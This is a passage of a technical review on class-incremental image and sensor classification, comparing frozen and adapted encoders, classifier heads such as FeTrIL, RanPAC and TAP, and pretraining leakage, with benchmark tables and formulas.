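If an encoder stops training after the first task in a sequence, all later classes are unseen, and how close they are to the first ones depends on the order in which classes arrive. But the encoder cannot forget, because it always gives the same image the same features. The stored centre of an old class therefore stays correct even if the old images are gone.

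Many systems cannot keep old images, for reasons of privacy or memory, so they cannot recompute a class's stored centre when further training changes the encoder. For example, if the features of bicycles centre on the point (4, 0) and training moves them to around (1, 3), the stored centre stays at (4, 0) and is wrong. Freezing the encoder after the first task prevents this, but later tasks then cannot add features that were not needed to tell the first classes apart.

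### From the first task to the last

In the running example, the engineer freezes the encoder after training on the first 60 kinds and stores the centre of each. Whenever ten new kinds arrive, the engineer stores their centres too and deletes the images, because a nearest-centre classifier uses only the encoder and the centres. With 512 features, 100 centres take 51,200 numbers, less than half a per cent of the 11.4 million weights in a ResNet-18.

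Chen and Chang (2023), in *Rotation Augmented Distillation for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning with Detailed Analysis*, used this procedure as a baseline. On TinyImageNet, with 100 of the 200 classes in the first task, accuracy on old classes still fell by about 9 points from its earlier peak. The usual measures count this as forgetting, but the features and centres had not changed, and accuracy fell only because there were more classes to confuse with the old ones.

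Panos, Kobe and colleagues (2023), in *First Session Adaptation*, follow a similar schedule with an encoder already pretrained on outside data.

### Heads that need no old images

The nearest-centre rule does not account for how the features of a class vary. According to *FeCAM*, the rule works well when the encoder was trained on all the classes together. Because unseen classes tend to form looser clusters, many systems store more information about each class than its centre.

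Linear discriminant analysis adds one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features vary around their class centres. The head is then linear, with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c

As in RanDumb's head, this reduces the weight of noisy directions. With 512 features, Σ has 262,144 entries. A separate matrix for each class would allow clusters of different shapes, but 100 of them would have 26 million entries, more than twice the number of weights in the encoder.

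Another option is ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹S

G is the sum of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all training images so far, S holds the sum of the feature vectors of each class, and λ limits the size of the weights. Because G and S are sums, the engineer can update them with new images and then delete the images. As with Jučas and Pan's head, the order of the classes does not affect the result.

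Most other linear heads need examples of both old and new classes during training. Petit, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *FeTrIL*, create stand-ins for the missing old examples by shifting the features of new images:

stand-in for old class p = f(x) + μ_p − μ_n

Here x is an image of a new class n. Suppose bicycles have their centre at (4, 0), scooters have theirs at (1, 5), and one scooter has features (2, 6). The scooter is offset from its centre by (1, 1), so adding the same offset to the bicycle centre puts the stand-in bicycle at (5, 1). The method needs only the old centres, but it assumes that bicycles vary in the same way as scooters.

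Comparing FeTrIL with DeeSIL, an older method with a frozen encoder, shows how much the classifier head can matter. DeeSIL trains the linear classifier for each class only against other classes from the same task. On TinyImageNet, with 100 classes in the first task and the rest split over five later tasks, average accuracy over the sequence was 49.8 per cent for DeeSIL and 54.8 for FeTrIL. With 20 later tasks, DeeSIL fell to 34.1 per cent and FeTrIL only to 52.2. Both encoders were trained on 100 classes in both settings, so DeeSIL's drop came from its classifier head.

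How the stand-ins are made matters less. *FeTrIL++* (2024) tried other ways of making them and of training the head, and the best of these raised average accuracy on TinyImageNet by less than half a percentage point.

Training only a head also takes little compute. On 100 ImageNet classes, FeTrIL took 64 minutes on a single processor thread for all the later tasks, while PASS, which retrains the encoder, took 11 hours on a graphics card.

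### Methods that hardly change their encoder

Many incremental methods keep training the encoder but use distillation, which penalises the network when its outputs or features differ from those of its previous version. Kim and Han tested how much such encoders learn after the first task. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five tasks of 100 classes each, with 20 stored images of every old class. They then fitted a new head to the encoders from the first and last tasks, using the data for all 1,000 classes, as they had done for their jointly trained encoders. Using all the data breaks the rules of class-incremental learning, but it separates the quality of the encoder from that of the head.

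| Method | Encoder after first task, new head | Encoder after last task, new head | After last task, own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.4 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | 41.0 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | 43.3 |
| SSIL | 62.5 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| POD | 62.9 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 59.0 |
| Frozen encoder | 62.9 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

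Five methods designed to keep learning (LUCIR, AANet, SSIL, POD and AFC) ended with encoders at most one point better than the ones they had after the first task. LUCIR and POD had almost equally good encoders, but their final accuracies with their own heads differed by more than 17 points. Comparing only these accuracies would suggest that POD had learned much better features.

Kim and Han then froze an encoder deliberately. For each new task, they trained only the head weights for that task's classes, for about 10 passes through the data instead of the usual 90 to 120, and stored no old images. DER was the only existing incremental method that did better than this frozen encoder. SSIL scored 0.7 points lower, but it was trained on the classes in a different order, so the difference means little.

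The frozen system still finished 10.3 points below joint training. A new head fitted to all the data would have recovered 2.4 of these points, and the other 7.9 were due to the encoder. Half of the test classes had been seen by the encoder, so its loss on the unseen classes may be larger than 7.9 points. If joint training did not help with the 500 seen classes, the encoder's loss on the 500 unseen classes would average about 16 points.

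DER (Dynamically Expandable Representation) learns new features by freezing the existing encoder and training an additional one for each new task. The head uses features from all the encoders, and after the last task DER holds six complete networks. Kim and Han found that the early layers change little even under plain fine-tuning, so they made a version of DER that adds only a new last stage for each task, which cut the computation by about 65 per cent and raised the score with a new head from 66.9 to 68.4 per cent.

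### Half the classes or a tenth

These results come from a sequence that starts with half of the classes, which favours a frozen encoder. FeTrIL beat ten other methods in 11 of 12 configurations, but all 12 started with 40 to 50 per cent of the classes. Kim and Han also ran sequences that started with 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The next table gives the accuracy on all 1,000 classes with a new head.

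| Classes in first task | AFC after first task | AFC after last task | DER after last task | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
| 100 | 42.1 | 48.8 | 64.8 | 70.8 |

The AFC scores after the first task show how well a frozen encoder would do. When the first task contains a tenth of the classes instead of half, this score is about 21 points lower, while DER's final score is only two points lower. Training AFC on nine further tasks added 6.7 points, far less than DER gained. So when the first task is small, a frozen encoder misses features it could have learned from later classes. However, DER ends this sequence with ten networks, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

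Chen and Chang made a milder comparison on TinyImageNet, starting with half or a quarter of the 200 classes and adding the rest in ten tasks. They tested the frozen baseline, FeTrIL, and their own method, RAD, which keeps training the encoder. RAD adds rotated copies of the images as extra classes and uses distillation to keep the features close to those of the first encoder.

| Method | Encoder after first task | 100 first classes | 50 first classes |
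|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre | frozen | 53.0 | 43.3 |
| FeTrIL | frozen | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| RAD | keeps training | 55.6 | 47.7 |

The nearest-centre baseline fell by almost 10 points, which Chen and Chang attribute to its dependence on the first task. But FeTrIL depends on the first task just as much and lost only 6.6 points, less than RAD's 7.9. The nearest-centre head evidently made the drop from narrower features larger than it had to be.

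The scores in this table are averages over the whole sequence, so they understate the loss of accuracy. A sequence that starts with 50 classes includes early tests with fewer classes to tell apart, which raise the average. Chen and Chang also compared accuracy on the newest classes with that of a network trained on all classes so far. The nearest-centre baseline was 20.9 points behind that network when it started with 100 classes and 34.6 points behind when it started with 50.

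*An Analysis of Initial Training Strategies for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Petit, Soumm and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 datasets, including food, faces, traffic signs and drawings, with either a tenth or half of the classes in the first task. When the initial training of a ResNet-50 used only labelled data from the first task, the frozen encoder averaged 53.7 per cent accuracy with linear discriminant analysis and 51.0 with FeTrIL. BSIL, which keeps training the encoder without storing old images, averaged 44.9.

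Training the first encoder without labels did not help here. With the discriminant head, the better of two label-free methods averaged 49.6 per cent. Gallardo and colleagues found that label-free training did help when they trained encoders on 10 ImageNet classes, but some of the first tasks here contained only about 800 images, perhaps too few for it to work.

In a separate analysis, Petit and colleagues found that whether the first task contained a tenth or half of the classes did not by itself predict average accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the other results, because only 3 of the 13 ways of preparing the encoder relied on the first task alone. The other ten used outside data, which makes the first task less important. Average accuracy also favours small first tasks, because the later tests cover fewer classes on average. For a dataset of 100 classes, the tests after the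 first task covered an average of 60 classes when the first task contained a tenth of them and 77.5 when it contained half.

### A worked case with sensor data

*TRACE* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how many classes the first encoder needs. It uses sensor recordings and adds two classes with each task, such as two hand gestures or two sports activities. TRACE trains a small convolutional network on the first two classes and then freezes it. The network receives the recording and its frequency spectrum, and the features combine the outputs of all four of its blocks, 576 numbers in total.

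Each class then gets its own autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature vector to 20 numbers and reconstructs the original from them. The autoencoder for walking trains only on walking features, so it usually reconstructs those well and features of other activities badly. TRACE assigns a new recording to the class whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error. Adding a class doesn't change the existing autoencoders.

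To measure the effect of the encoder's training, Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with encoders trained on different numbers of classes. The table gives the final accuracy on all classes in each dataset.

| Classes used to train the encoder | HAR (6 classes) | UWave (8) | DailySports (18) | GrabMyo (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 92.8 | 98.7 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 98.5 | 82.5 |
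| 4 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 86.7 |
| 8 | – | – | 99.2 | 91.3 |
| All | 94.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 | 95.2 |

On HAR, UWave and DailySports, which record human movement, the untrained encoder was already within about five points of the one trained on all classes. Training the encoder therefore adds little on these datasets, and freezing it early does little harm. On GrabMyo, however, which records electrical activity in forearm and wrist muscles during hand gestures, training on all classes raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Training on two classes gave 8.6 points, or about 40 per cent of that gain, while four classes gave 60 per cent and eight gave 82 per cent.

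These percentages come from tests that mix seen and unseen classes, so they do not measure transfer alone. With eight training classes, the encoder has already seen half of the GrabMyo test classes. Mao and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fixed group of classes that none of the compared encoders had trained on. Going from two training classes to eight raised accuracy on this group by 8.1 points, almost as much as the 8.9 points for all 16 classes, so most of the improvement carried over to new gestures. More training classes also meant more recordings, so part of the improvement may come from the additional data.

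The choice of head mattered even more on GrabMyo. The next table compares three heads on the same features from an encoder trained on two classes. The middle head describes each class by its mean and the 20 directions in which its features vary most.

| Head | HAR | UWave | DailySports | WISDM | GrabMyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 78.6 | 66.5 | 74.3 | 23.7 | 32.7 |
| Mean and 20 directions | 89.7 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
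| Autoencoder | 90.0 | 93.2 | 98.5 | 79.7 | 82.1 |

On GrabMyo, classifying by the nearest class mean scored 49 points lower than using autoencoders, so testing only class means would have made the frozen features look nearly useless for these gestures. Autoencoders scored 73.8 per cent even on an untrained encoder, more than twice as much as class means on the trained one.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which layers the features came from. When TRACE took features only from the last of its four blocks, accuracy on GrabMyo fell from 82.5 to 61.5 per cent. This fits the second view, since training a network to separate two gestures does little to preserve other information in its last layers. But the last block provides only 128 features instead of 576, so having fewer features may explain part of the drop.

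TRACE stored 9 MiB on average, compared with 526 MiB for TS-ACL, which expands the features to thousands of dimensions and fits a linear head with an exact solution. TS-ACL was slightly more accurate on UWave and WISDM but scored only 61.8 per cent on GrabMyo. TRACE scored about the same on GrabMyo when it used only the last block, so the full method's advantage there may come as much from its features as from its autoencoders.

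### What further training adds and loses

An encoder that keeps training after the first task can learn features from each new task that help with classes still to come. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) calls this knowledge accumulation and measures it by the accuracy of a linear probe on a task that the encoder never trains on. Feature forgetting is the loss of probe accuracy on a task that the encoder did train on, after it trains on other tasks.

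Hess and colleagues divided miniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes each, trained a network on 19 of them in turn without protection against forgetting, and held out the last task for testing. Probe accuracy on the held-out task rose gradually as the network trained on more tasks. An encoder frozen after the first task would not have gained this improvement.

Earlier studies had found that features forget much less than a network's outputs do. Hess and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because probes already do fairly well on a task before the encoder trains on it. They therefore measure forgetting relative to what the encoder gained:

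relative forgetting = (accuracy just after training − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after training − accuracy before training)

In a hypothetical example, probe accuracy on a task is 60 per cent before the encoder trains on it, 70 just afterwards and 61 after several more tasks. The loss is only 9 points, but that is 90 per cent of the gain. In the experiments, the network on most tasks lost nearly all of what it had gained, in both its features and its outputs.

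The first few tasks seemed to be exceptions. To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end of the sequence, probes on the two networks were almost equally accurate on the omitted task. So the first network had kept little from that task that it could not have learned from the others.

They also compared the final encoder's features with the combined features of copies saved after each task. The combined features were substantially better for the held-out task, which suggests that forgetting slows accumulation. DER also keeps every old encoder, which may explain why it did so well from a small first task.

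In Kim and Han's test, by contrast, plain fine-tuning lowered the encoder's score from 60.4 to 52.2 per cent. The size of the first task probably explains much of the difference. An encoder trained on five classes has learned little and can gain from almost any new task, whereas one trained on 500 has much more to lose, and each later task contains only 100 classes. The tests also differ, because Hess and colleagues measured accuracy on five new classes and Kim and Han measured it on all 1,000, half of which came from the first task.

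Keeping old encoders and adding new ones does not guarantee that the new ones learn what is missing. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, point out that training weakens once a few features suffice. For a network with K classes, they show that the signal that changes an image's features is at most

2W(K − 1)e^(−m)

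where W limits the size of the head's weights and m is the lead of the right class over its closest rival. When the lead grows from 3 to 8, this limit shrinks by a factor of about 150. An encoder that can tell its current birds apart by their beaks thus has little reason to learn wing patterns, even if later species differ only in their wings. In a test of DER on 200 bird species, old species were more often mistaken for new ones when the two were more alike.

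### Moving the old centres

A system that keeps training a single encoder without storing images has to estimate where its old class centres have moved. Semantic drift compensation (2020) computes the features of the current task's images before and after the encoder's update, and moves each old centre by the average shift of the features near it. If the features around the bicycle centre moved by (−3, 3) on average, the centre moves from (4, 0) to (1, 3). The estimate is poor when no current image lies near the old class. *Task-recency bias strikes back* (2024) extends such corrections to class covariances.

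On CIFAR-100, FeTrIL averaged 66.3 per cent accuracy over five later tasks and 61.5 per cent over 20, compared with 56.8 and 58.9 per cent for semantic drift compensation. These sequences started with 40 or 50 of the 100 classes, which favours FeTrIL's frozen encoder.

Mao and colleagues tested a newer method, learnable drift compensation (2024), in sequences that start with only two classes. It trains a small mapping from old features to new ones on the current data and applies it to the stored class centres. It averaged 44.0 per cent over the five sensor datasets, against 88.9 for TRACE. A fairer comparison is with class means on TRACE's frozen encoder, which averaged 55.2 per cent, because both methods classify by distance to class centres. Drift compensation was slightly better than class means on UWave and GrabMyo and slightly worse on WISDM. Most of the gap between the two came from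 DailySports, where drift compensation scored 28.1 per cent and class means scored 74.3.

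## Starting the sequence from a broadly pretrained encoder

An encoder trained only on a small first task has seen few classes, and once frozen, it can't learn from more. Much current work avoids this problem by starting from an encoder pretrained on a large outside collection, such as ImageNet or hundreds of millions of captioned web images. In the running example, the engineer could download such an encoder, freeze it before the first task, and treat all 100 kinds of image as new classes.

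When the sequence starts from a broadly pretrained encoder, the features no longer depend on the size of the first task. *TAP* tests SimpleCIL, which keeps a pretrained encoder frozen and stores only the mean feature of each class. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was 76.6 per cent whether the first task contained a tenth of the classes or half of them. In Kim and Han's ImageNet sequences, where the encoder learned only from the first task, starting with half the classes instead of a tenth raised accuracy by about 21 points.

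However, it becomes unclear which classes are really unseen. The pretraining data may contain the classes that arrive later, and sometimes even their labels.

### Classes the encoder may already know

*Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) includes a deliberately extreme case in which the encoders had already been trained on images of every "new" class. It divides miniImageNet into 20 tasks and starts from encoders pretrained on ImageNet, which includes miniImageNet.

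In *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the same problem affects few-shot incremental learning. In their miniImageNet test, a system trains on 60 classes and then learns the other 40, five at a time, from five labelled images per class. They compared vision transformers pretrained on different datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the best accuracy on the first 60 classes, but they warn that it "leaks information".

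The leak does not explain all of the benefit of pretraining in this test. The transformer scored 87.4 per cent on the first 60 classes with ImageNet pretraining and 37.4 per cent without it, but transformers need far more data than 60 classes provide. A smaller ResNet-12 scored 84.2 per cent without pretraining. After the last task, the ResNet-12 scored 58.5 per cent on all 100 classes and the pretrained transformer scored 59.9 per cent. The transformer's pretraining used no labels, so the model had seen the later classes without learning which images belonged together.

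Bao and colleagues also report results for PriViLege, which uses a larger pretrained model. It scored 96.7 per cent on the first 60 miniImageNet classes and 94.1 per cent on all 100. On the CUB-200 bird species, its score fell from 82.2 to 75.1 per cent as the number of classes doubled. If PriViLege's encoder learned the miniImageNet classes from ImageNet's labels, its miniImageNet scores are weak evidence about transfer to unseen classes.

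Even without labels, an encoder's training data may include many images that resemble the test classes. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data of DINOv2, a widely used label-free encoder. DINOv2's developers searched the web for images close to those in ImageNet and other standard collections, including ones of flowers, food, cars and aircraft. They removed near-copies of the test images, but not other images of the same classes.

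Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, tried to remove the overlap by discarding the 389 of 1,000 ImageNet classes that matched or resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. They pretrained a small vision transformer on the other 611. They kept its pretrained weights fixed during the sequence of tasks, but let each method train adapters, small extra layers inside the network.

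Pretraining still raised final accuracy, averaged over five sequences, from 46.9 to 66.9 per cent for DER++, which stores some old images, and from 32.4 to 68.3 per cent for PASS, which stores none. The adapters kept learning, so this is not a pure test of frozen features, but overlapping classes can't explain the gains.

The test is stricter than necessary in one respect, because discarding every class that resembles a test class produces a themed split, in which the test classes are further from the seen ones than randomly drawn classes would be. Pretraining the encoder on 611 random ImageNet classes, with only exact matches to the test classes removed, would test the original question more directly.

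*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) used the same list of 389 classes to check whether a leak explained its method's gains. The method learns prompts (small trainable inputs) for a pretrained encoder. The researchers recomputed the prompts' starting values without the overlapping classes and concluded that a leak did not explain the gains.

Classes are hard to remove from CLIP's training data because its images have captions instead of class labels. CLIP also turns text into features, so it can classify an image without any labelled examples by comparing the image's features with those of each class name. Its accuracy at this gives some idea of what it learned in pretraining. In *TAP*, this accuracy was 78.5 per cent on car models and 85.5 per cent on food, so pretraining evidently covered these classes, even though they count as new in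 the incremental sequence.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret. CLIP reached 18.5 per cent on aircraft models when it classified them using their names, but 47.9 per cent when the same frozen image features were compared with class means. Its image features therefore separate the aircraft models better than its text features identify them.

### Simple heads on pretrained features

*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai et al., 2023) introduced SimpleCIL, which uses the class means as the weights of the head. It beat the best existing methods without training anything during the sequence.

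RanPAC, which McDonnell and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a more flexible head. It multiplies the frozen features by a fixed random matrix R and applies a nonlinear function φ, such as one that sets negative values to zero:

h(x) = φ(R·f(x))

It then fits a linear head to h(x) with an exact formula, much like the ridge regression described earlier. The nonlinear step is needed because a linear head on R·f(x) alone could compute only what a linear head on f(x) already can. With the nonlinearity, one of the new features might be max(0, a − b), which equals a − b when feature a exceeds feature b and zero otherwise, a function that no weighted sum of a and b can compute.

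TAP stores a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. With CLIP's 512 features, each matrix has far too many entries to estimate well from a small number of images. TAP therefore mixes each class's own estimate Σ̂_c with an average over all classes:

Σ_c = (1 − α)·Σ_shared + α·Σ̂_c + λI

The last term keeps the matrix invertible. TAP scores an image with features z by

−½(z − μ_c)·Σ_c⁻¹(z − μ_c) − ½ log|Σ_c|

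The first part is the distance to the class mean, with less weight on noisy directions, as in linear discriminant analysis. The second part prevents too many images from being assigned to widely spread classes.

The mixing is the most important part of TAP. On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes in various artistic styles, final accuracy was 71.2 per cent with separate covariances and 81.3 per cent with α = 0.1. SimpleCIL reached 74.6 per cent using class means alone, so poorly estimated covariances were worse than none. Combining the result with CLIP's predictions from class names raised accuracy to 82.9 per cent, and choosing the best wording for each class added 0.2 points.

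The next table gives final percent accuracy when the classes arrive in ten equal tasks. ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. RAPF and HASTEN adapt to each new task, and the other methods leave CLIP's features unchanged.

| Method | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | ObjectNet | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 77.3 | 71.4 | 18.5 | 26.4 | 62.4 |
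| SimpleCIL | 74.6 | 76.6 | 47.9 | 40.1 | 72.4 |
| FeCAM | 76.4 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 39.2 | 75.9 |
| RAPF | 79.8 | 80.9 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 67.4 |
| HASTEN | 80.8 | 82.4 | 57.3 | 46.0 | 77.6 |
| TAP | 83.1 | 84.2 | 64.6 | 49.2 | 80.6 |

The best adapting method beat class means by about five points on average but fell three points short of TAP. RAPF did worse than class means. So adaptation helped less here than a better head on the same frozen features. The comparison used only one class order, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Training on ImageNet-R took 161 seconds with TAP, but about 1,700 and 2,400 seconds with two of the adapting methods.

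Class names are most useful when labelled images are scarce. Bensaid and colleagues estimate a class's centre from n labelled images with average features x̄ and from the features t of its name:

centre = (n·x̄ + κ·t)/(n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

Here σ² is the spread of the images around the true centre, and τ² measures how far the name's features tend to lie from that centre. A name therefore counts as κ labelled images. In their tests, the best value of κ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for a newer encoder, PE-Core. With κ = 4, the name makes up 80 per cent of the estimate when there is one labelled image and 20 per cent when there are 16.

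### Adapting never, once or at every task

If a pretrained encoder is not good enough as is, the engineer can train it further before freezing it. Panos and colleagues do this on the first task only, to adapt the encoder to the new kind of image.

In *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics*, Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026) compared this choice with the alternatives on ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes arrived in ten tasks. They simulated federated learning, in which the images stay on separate devices and only summaries reach a central server. The encoder was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and adaptation meant training adapters inside it.

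| When the encoder adapts | Final accuracy | Average over the sequence | Energy (Wh) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66.0 | 74.1 | 504 | 122 |
| First task only | 72.0 | 80.1 | 588 | 142 |
| Every task | 72.2 | 81.8 | 2,400 | 480 |

Adapting once gave 97 per cent of the gain in final accuracy, using about a quarter of the energy. It gave only about 77 per cent of the gain in average accuracy, so continued adaptation did help during the sequence. Most of that advantage had disappeared by the end.

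One adaptation was probably enough because all the classes differed from the pretraining images in a similar way. The encoder had already been trained on photographs of ordinary objects, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artworks of such objects. Training on the first task could adapt the encoder to artistic styles, which also helped with later classes. If the first task contained sketches and the second microscope images, adapting to the sketches would probably do little for the second task.

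Keeping the encoder frozen should work best when it is strong and the new images resemble its training data. Bensaid and colleagues compared a linear head on frozen features with CLIP-LoRA, which fine-tunes the encoders through small weight updates, on 11 datasets with 16 labelled images per class. With CLIP, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.4 to 83.1 per cent. With PE-Core-L, a larger and more accurate model, both methods scored 91.4 per cent. These were separate few-shot tasks, so the comparison does not measure any harm fine-tuning might do to earlier classes.

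Adding a second frozen encoder can help more than adapting the first. When Bensaid and colleagues combined CLIP's features with those of DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, accuracy rose to 87.2 per cent, four points higher than with fine-tuning CLIP. However, every image must then pass through two networks.

Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder helps more when the encoder has seen fewer classes. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Strong Pre-trained Models*, Wu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) pretrained ResNet-10 encoders on different numbers of classes and tested them on new ones. Fine-tuning the encoder beat freezing it by a large margin when there were few pretraining classes. The margin shrank as the number of pretraining classes grew, but fine-tuning was still better with 800.

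The number of pretraining classes also affected how much of the network to retrain. With 40 to 200 classes, nearly all the layers needed retraining for good results, but with 800, retraining more than the last of the four blocks lowered accuracy on the new classes. This test did not consider accuracy on the old classes, which further training can also reduce. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the original last block and train a copy of it for the new classes.

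Zhou and colleagues' method, Aper, also keeps the pretrained encoder's features and combines them with those of an adapted version. If the adapted features are too narrow for later classes, the head can still use the original ones.

Adapting the encoder at every task should help when later tasks bring new kinds of image and the system can preserve what it learned earlier. Without that protection, adapting can greatly reduce accuracy. In a federated CIFAR-100 test by Dopico-Castro and colleagues, four methods that fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 at every task finished with 5 to 38 per cent accuracy, while two that kept the encoder frozen scored 52 and 58 per cent. Some of the loss came from averaging updates from devices with different classes, so the gap would probably be smaller on a single machine.

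Choosing a different encoder may remove the need to adapt. Given only the class names, CLIP scored 77.3 per cent on ImageNet-R, more than the ImageNet-21K encoder scored after adapting to every task. The two tests differ in more than the encoder, but the web images used to train CLIP probably include many more drawings and other artworks than ImageNet-21K does.

### When the pretraining data are too different

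A large pretraining collection helps little if it contains the wrong kind of image. Bao and colleagues found that transformers pretrained on faces or on satellite and aerial images did poorly on miniImageNet. Dopico-Castro and colleagues expect similar problems when an encoder trained on ordinary photographs has to classify medical or satellite images.

Proteins are a harder test because most incremental methods come from research on images. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* compares nine such methods on five frozen protein encoders and two datasets. One dataset has 348 classes of enzyme reaction, and the other has 4,788 classes based on the standard enzyme numbering. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, for three of the encoders. ESM2 and ProtBert use a protein's sequence, while GearNet-Edge uses its three-dimensional structure. EASE combines several transformed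 versions of the features.

| Method | ESM2, 348 classes | ProtBert, 348 classes | GearNet, 348 classes | ESM2, 4,788 classes | ProtBert, 4,788 classes | GearNet, 4,788 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM | 75.0 | 69.6 | 43.4 | 55.8 | 30.2 | 37.7 |
| RanPAC | 74.3 | 65.8 | 21.8 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 26.1 |
| EASE | 55.4 | 43.7 | 29.4 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 44.7 |
| Joint training of the head | 73.9 | 65.5 | 52.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 68.4 |

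No method was reliable on every encoder. RanPAC was the best of the nine methods on the larger dataset with the other four encoders, but with GearNet-Edge on the smaller dataset, it scored only half as much as FeCAM. FeCAM did well on the smaller dataset but poorly on the larger one. The rankings stayed broadly the same when the researcher grouped the classes into tasks differently, so class order was not their main cause.

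The last row shows how much of the failure comes from the features. Here, a small network was trained on features from the same frozen encoders, but with all classes at once. On the larger dataset, it scored 99.5 per cent with ESM2 and ProtBert, so their features contain almost everything the task requires. RanPAC's shortfall of 17 to 21 points there comes from its head and from learning the classes in sequence. With GearNet-Edge, even joint training reached only 52.1 and 68.4 per cent, so its features are probably part of the problem.

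Each method used the same settings for every encoder and dataset. This is a fair test of whether a method works without adjustment, but tuning might improve the weakest results. RanPAC's low scores on GearNet-Edge therefore don't show that random projections are unsuitable for protein structures in general.

### Prompts that suit only the seen classes

Tuning on seen classes can harm performance on unseen ones even if the encoder's weights never change. A model such as CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with sentences like "a photo of a sparrow". CoOp, a prompt-learning method, replaces the words around the class name with vectors that it trains on labelled images. It then reuses these vectors with the names of other classes.

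Bensaid and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets. In each, they trained the method on half of the classes, with 16 labelled images per class, and then tested it on images from the other half, giving it only the class names. The table gives the accuracy on these unseen classes. The figures for CLIP come from earlier work.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | CoOp |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.2 | 63.2 |
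| SigLIP | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| PE-Core, smaller version | 85.8 | 81.3 |

For PE-Core, the learned prompt lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The larger PE-Core-L scores 88.9 per cent with hand-written prompts, but comparing that with CoOp's 81.3 would mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of model size.

This resembles the second view's account of features that become too narrow, but CoOp leaves the image features unchanged. Instead, the text that serves as the classifier becomes too specialised. A nearest-centre head built on the same image features from a few labelled images of the unseen classes would not be affected.

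Learned prompts do not always cause this harm. KgCoOp penalises prompts for moving away from the hand-written one, and it raised PE-Core's accuracy on unseen classes from 85.8 to 86.8 per cent. PromptSRC, which also limits how far the model can drift, scored 86.3 per cent, but its training was unstable and this figure comes from a single successful run. PromptSRC also adds trainable inputs to the image encoder, so the image features can change even though the encoder's weights do not.
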